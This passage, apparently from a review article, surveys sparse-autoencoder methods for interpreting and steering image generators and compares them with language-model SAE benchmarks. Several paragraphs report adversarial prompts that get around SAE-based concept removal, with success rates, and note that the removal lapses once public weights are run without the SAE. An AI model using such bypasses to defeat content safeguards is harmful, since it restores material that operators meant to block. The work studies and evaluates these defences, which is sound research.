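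Removing more concepts also does more damage to the others. With nine objects removed, SAEmnesia still suppressed them in 92.4% of images, against 64% for SAeUron, but average accuracy on the concepts that should have remained was only 60.9% with SAEmnesia and 48.4% with SAeUron. Styles are much easier to remove. Cywiński and Deja removed six in sequence with little effect on other concepts, while the fine-tuned models they used for comparison got steadily worse.

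### Finding the object without steering

Strong negative edits can also spoil the picture. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) show that horses turn into visible artefacts when the edit is strong and remain in the image when it is weak. The researchers trace this to activations that the generator never produces by itself. At typical strengths, the edited values are spread much more widely than normal ones.

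Their alternative uses the SAE only to find the object. To remove horses, for example, the method finds each position where a horse feature is more active than its average. It replaces the generator's activation vector there with one from a randomly chosen position in the same picture where no horse feature is active, so there is no strength to tune. The best version averaged 95.3% on UnlearnCanvas objects, 3.8 points more than SAEmnesia and about one point more than SalUn.

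Cassano and colleagues argue that this keeps activations within the generator's normal range, since every vector comes from the generator. That is true of each vector separately, but the combination may still be unusual, such as a patch of sky in the middle of a meadow. The method also needs some part of the picture to be free of the concept. If the features are active everywhere, it uses random noise instead, so it is poorly suited to removing a style that covers the whole image.

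### Removed, or only suppressed?

None of these edits removes anything from the generator. As Cassano and colleagues point out, detaching the SAE restores the original model exactly. This is convenient for a company that runs the generator on its own servers and wants different rules for different users. But the edits offer no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the generator without the SAE. PEAK, Jiang and colleagues' method, avoids this problem by changing the weights.

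Suppression can also fail while the SAE is running. ESSI's classifier-based strengths are meant to make at least 95% of an object's positions unrecognisable in down.2.1, yet the object survived in 32% of the finished pictures. Baker notes that later blocks and the prompt can restore a concept. Later blocks still receive prompt words such as "horse", regardless of the edit.

People may also write prompts designed to get around the block. For styles, Cywiński and Deja found that such prompts hardly reduced SAeUron's success but made several fine-tuned models much less reliable. For objects, the outcome depends on the attacker's access to the model. In tests by Cassano and colleagues, an attack with full access cut SAeUron's success from 83.7% to 34.2% and SAEmnesia's from 97.6% to 57.5%. An attack without that access lowered success only slightly, from 82.0% to 79.5% for SAeUron and from 97.5%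 to 97.0% for SAEmnesia.

Cywiński and Deja think that the first kind of attack looks more successful than it is. The classifier must name one of the 20 objects, so when a picture contains none of them, its answer is close to a guess, and the attack counts as a success if that answer is the removed object. In their test, the CLIP similarity between the pictures and the removed object's name rose only from 0.233 to 0.240 after successful attacks. The same weakness also inflates ordinary removal scores, since a ruined picture counts as a successful removal if the classifier names a different object.

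Concept Steerers also worked well against prompts of this kind. Across four collections of them, it reduced the average rate of nudity from 87.1% to 4.3%, although the SAE had not seen such prompts in training. Kim and Ghadiyaram describe this as the best overall robustness, but in their own results a fine-tuning method, MACE, had a lower rate of 1.7%.

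## How do these features compare with those found in language models?

Researchers applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to image generators with few changes from the versions used on language models, and the features found in the two kinds of model have much in common. However, SAEs have faced harder tests on language models, and simpler methods outperformed them in several of those tests. Researchers have repeated only some of the tests on image generators.

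### What carried over and what changed

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin and colleagues used a language-model SAE design unchanged for FLUX.1, although they had to rescale the SAE's inputs. Automated labelling needed only a model that could process images. Most of the differences come from the image generators.

| | Language model | Image generator |
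|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Linear, often with TopK | The same |
| Labels | A language model reads texts that activate the feature | A vision-language model looks at images that activate it |
| Steering | Add the feature's direction | The same |
| Position | A place in a sequence of words | A place on a grid |
| Context available at a position | Usually only the earlier words | The whole picture |
| Passes through the network | One per new word | One per denoising step, or two with guidance |
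| Preview of a feature's effect | A list of words it promotes | An image made from an empty prompt |

A feature in an ordinary language model can depend only on the current word and the words before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model has the same activation at "bar" in both, so no feature at that position can represent a pub in one sentence and a metal rod in the other. In an image generator, self-attention connects all positions, so a feature for a dog's ear can depend on the rest of the dog.

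Neighbouring positions in a picture also tend to be more alike than neighbouring words. Two adjacent patches often show the same fur or sky, so the 256 positions of an SDXL Turbo image vary much less than 256 independent examples would. This may be why Huang and colleagues got a higher cosine similarity in *TIDE* when they trained on only a sixteenth of each image's positions. Shabalin and colleagues suggest a convolutional encoder, which would take each position's neighbours into account.

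A language model's last layer turns an activation vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Researchers can apply that layer directly to a feature's direction to list the words the feature promotes. This technique, called the logit lens, takes little computation. An image generator's last layer predicts noise, so researchers have to generate a picture to see what a feature does. The empty-prompt test takes more computation than the logit lens, but it includes the effect of all the later layers, which the logit lens skips.

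### Better reconstruction, but not always better features

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds, trained on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, on eight measures. Several of these test whether features keep concepts separate. In one, they copied feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. In another, they started with a classifier that was meant to recognise professions but also relied on gender, and checked whether switching off a few gender features made it more accurate.

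SAEs that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than TopK SAEs but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues also give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited features, only one active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a separate feature for every input, but nobody would learn anything from it.

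Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features improved reconstruction and the scores for automated labels, but made most kinds of SAE worse at separating concepts. An average of 50 to 150 active features was a reasonable compromise between the measures. Surkov and colleagues used 10 and 160 for SDXL Turbo, one below that range and one above it, though the best range for images may be different.

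Xu and colleagues reached the same conclusion about reconstruction with their 150 dictionaries for diffusion transformers. But they measured how many features were in use and had enough example images, a more basic requirement than separating concepts. They also did not train any Matryoshka SAEs, so their comparison omits the most promising design in SAEBench.

### Simple methods that beat language-model SAEs

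In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting and adding concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each model and layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths, choosing the best one on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

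| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (small added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is the simplest alternative. It subtracts the average activation in texts without the concept from the average in texts with it. Using 144 examples, it beat the SAE at both detection and steering. Choosing the SAE feature with the same examples made detection far better but steering slightly worse. According to the benchmark paper, the SAEs did poorly partly because their automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

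In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results from using SAEs to detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests to a Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 requests from other datasets, some disguised with tricks absent from the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier on the original activations, had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new requests. Single SAE features did much worse. Classifiers using about 20 features fitted the training data but did noticeably worse on the new requests, although the team had expected sparse features to generalise better.

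Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data, because one feature responded to question marks and only the harmless requests contained questions. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such flaws about as well (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

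Smith and colleagues at DeepMind decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, while keeping SAEs as one tool among others. They named unlearning in diffusion models as one of the few encouraging applications. They also warned against averaging interpretability scores equally over features. An SAE could have thousands of features that each detect one rare pair of words, and a few unreadable ones that account for most of the reconstruction. Its average score would be high, even though most of the features active on a typical text would be unreadable. They therefore weight each feature by how often it is active. The specificity scores for SDXL Turbo could benefit from the same correction.

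### Do better-chosen features solve the problem?

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers a partial defence. Its output score, which measures whether a feature produces what its direction promotes, works as follows:

1. Use the logit lens to list the 20 words that the feature promotes most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,".
3. Strengthen the feature and find the listed word that the model now ranks highest as the next word.
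4. Compute (1 − r/V) · p, where r is that word's rank, V is the number of words in the vocabulary and p is the word's probability. Subtract the same quantity without steering.

A Gemma 2 feature for "hair" scores 0.81, and steering with it produces sensible sentences about hair. A feature active on the word "primary" scores almost zero, and strong steering with it makes the model repeat "school".

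The researchers removed features with an output score below 0.1 and repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B. The SAE's steering score was 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Their rerun without the filter also scored higher than AxBench, at 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because they drew different instructions. The filter itself therefore raised the scores by 86% and 21%. It also excludes concepts whose features are unsuitable, while the published averages for the other methods include every concept. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07 for both layers.

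Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels, taken from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". They looked for the SAE features whose activity best matched each tag, kept the 50 best matches per forum that also passed an output-score filter, and chose a separate steering strength for each match. On several forums, the average AxBench score came close to the published LoRA result, but prompting was still better. The output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement came from the matching.

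The full title of Jørgensen and Hansen's paper says that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. This holds against the published score for difference in means, but they did not rerun that method or LoRA on their own topics. They also kept only the best matches for fairly common tags. The results are good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find a suitable feature.

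The dispute makes it especially important to compare SAEs for image generators with simple methods. In AxBench, which tests language models, the average SAE feature scored less than a fifth as high as prompting. In D-Scope, which tests image generators, the best single features achieved 62% to 88% of the gain from a new prompt. The two benchmarks measure different things, and D-Scope's scores are helped by choosing the steering strength on the same images used for scoring. Prompting also has a larger drawback for images, because a new prompt changes much more of the surrounding picture than steering a feature does, while AxBench doesn't require the rest of an answer to stay the same.

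The advice to use late layers may not apply to image generators. In Gemma 2, features in the first half of the network mostly have output scores near zero, and high scores are concentrated in the last third. In SDXL Turbo, down.2.1 runs before the other three main blocks, yet its features have some of the largest effects. The output score measures an immediate change in the next word, whereas an edit in down.2.1 can affect the image through all the later blocks.

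### Which tests have a counterpart for images?

| Test on language models | Closest equivalent for image generators |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction against usefulness | D-Scope's 150 dictionaries, with fewer measures of usefulness |
| Steering against simple methods | RIEBench and D-Scope, both without a reusable dense direction |
| Detecting harmful requests | D-Scope's nudity detector, which would need a linear probe as a rival |
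| Choosing features by their effect | Empty-prompt images, so far a test of features more than a way to choose them |
| SAEs on a random network | Apparently none |
| Feature splitting | Scattered examples, but no systematic measure in the main studies |
| Feature absorption | No direct measure in the main studies |
| Circuits | Suitable dictionaries, but no tracing between blocks in the SDXL Turbo study |

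In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. Some results for image generators look like splitting. For example, SAEmnesia and SAeUron needed several features to suppress nudity. A proper test would involve training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations and tracking what happens to each broad feature. Splitting isn't necessarily bad for steering. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, features with similar directions tend to steer about equally well in language models, so including the split ones can improve an edit.

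Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose the activation for a pig is m + p, where m represents mammals in general and p represents what is specific to pigs. An SAE could use two features, m and p, or one pig feature with the direction m + p. The second option uses one fewer active feature, so training for sparsity favours it. The mammal feature then stays inactive on pigs, even though the network still represents them as mammals. In language models, a feature for words that start with S can be active on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

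Absorption could partly explain why SDXL Turbo's features are often inactive in images that match their labels. It would also limit concept removal, because suppressing a mammal feature that is inactive on pigs would leave pigs untouched. Researchers could test for absorption by generating images of many dog breeds and checking whether a general dog feature is consistently inactive on a few of them. If a "dog" classifier fails on those breeds with the general feature alone but succeeds when the features for those breeds are added, absorption is a likely cause.

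A circuit is a set of features in different layers and their effects on one another. In SDXL Turbo, for instance, a tiger feature in down.2.1 might activate a stripe feature in up.0.1. Surkov and colleagues have dictionaries for both blocks and edit them together, but do not trace such links. In FLUX.1, the transcoders of Mazur and colleagues are a natural starting point for tracing circuits, because they link a layer's output to its input. Shabalin and colleagues consider SAEs on the text encoder less suitable for this.

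### Denoising without images

Diffusion language models help separate the effects of denoising from those of working with images. They begin with a row of masked words, predict all of them at once, keep some of the predictions and mask the rest again, repeating until no masks remain. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two ordinary language models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They trained 36 SAEs per model, across six layers and six levels of sparsity, each with about 16,000 features.

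Replacing an ordinary language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions worse. In the early layers of the diffusion language models, replacing them with reconstructions from SAEs with few active features sometimes made the predictions better. This may be because the SAE removes variation that the later layers can't use, but Wang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

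Denoising alone probably doesn't produce this benefit, because image generators have not shown it so far. For instance, when Huang and colleagues inserted an SAE at an early layer of PixArt-α, FID got worse. But FID measures finished images, whereas the result for text concerns the model's training loss. Inserting an SAE into an image generator and measuring the error in its predicted noise would be a closer comparison.

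To steer the model, Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. Their score is the gain in the concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The table gives the scores with 80 active features. For Dream, it uses the better of two SAEs, one trained on masked positions and the other on unmasked ones.

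| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 |

Dream did better at every layer except 14, most clearly at layer 27. Repeated denoising may help because the model can adapt the rest of the text to the added concept. However, Dream also gets much more steering, because it receives the direction at every position in all 30 steps. Choosing the better of two SAEs also favours it. The score for layer 27 includes an 18% fall in perplexity, which could mean more fluent text, but repetitive text can also have low perplexity.

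Steering during denoising therefore isn't unique to images, but this experiment doesn't include guidance, which can hide an edit.

Wang and colleagues also followed Dream's features over 128 steps on 800 school mathematics problems. When the model filled in its most confident words first, the features at masked positions changed early and then settled, and the model solved 56% to 59% of the problems. When it filled in words in random order, the features changed less and it solved 8%. SDXL's features also settle quickly, but an image generator denoises all positions together, so it has no equivalent choice of order.

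In both fields, SAEs trained on one model can work on a related model. SAEs trained on the base version of the language model Dream worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version, except at the deepest layer tested. Similarly, SDXL Turbo's SAEs have been reused in SDXL, and FLUX.1 Schnell's in FLUX.1 Dev, so transfer is not specific to images or to distillation.

Bhalla and colleagues (2026) and Lubana and colleagues (2026) have proposed temporal SAEs for text, which take the sequence of words into account. These are the closest parallel to ReSAE, whose sequence consists of denoising steps. However, each denoising step returns to the same place in the same picture, while the next word in a text is at a new position and usually has a different meaning. A feature that stays active is therefore more informative in text, where it may represent the topic of a whole paragraph.
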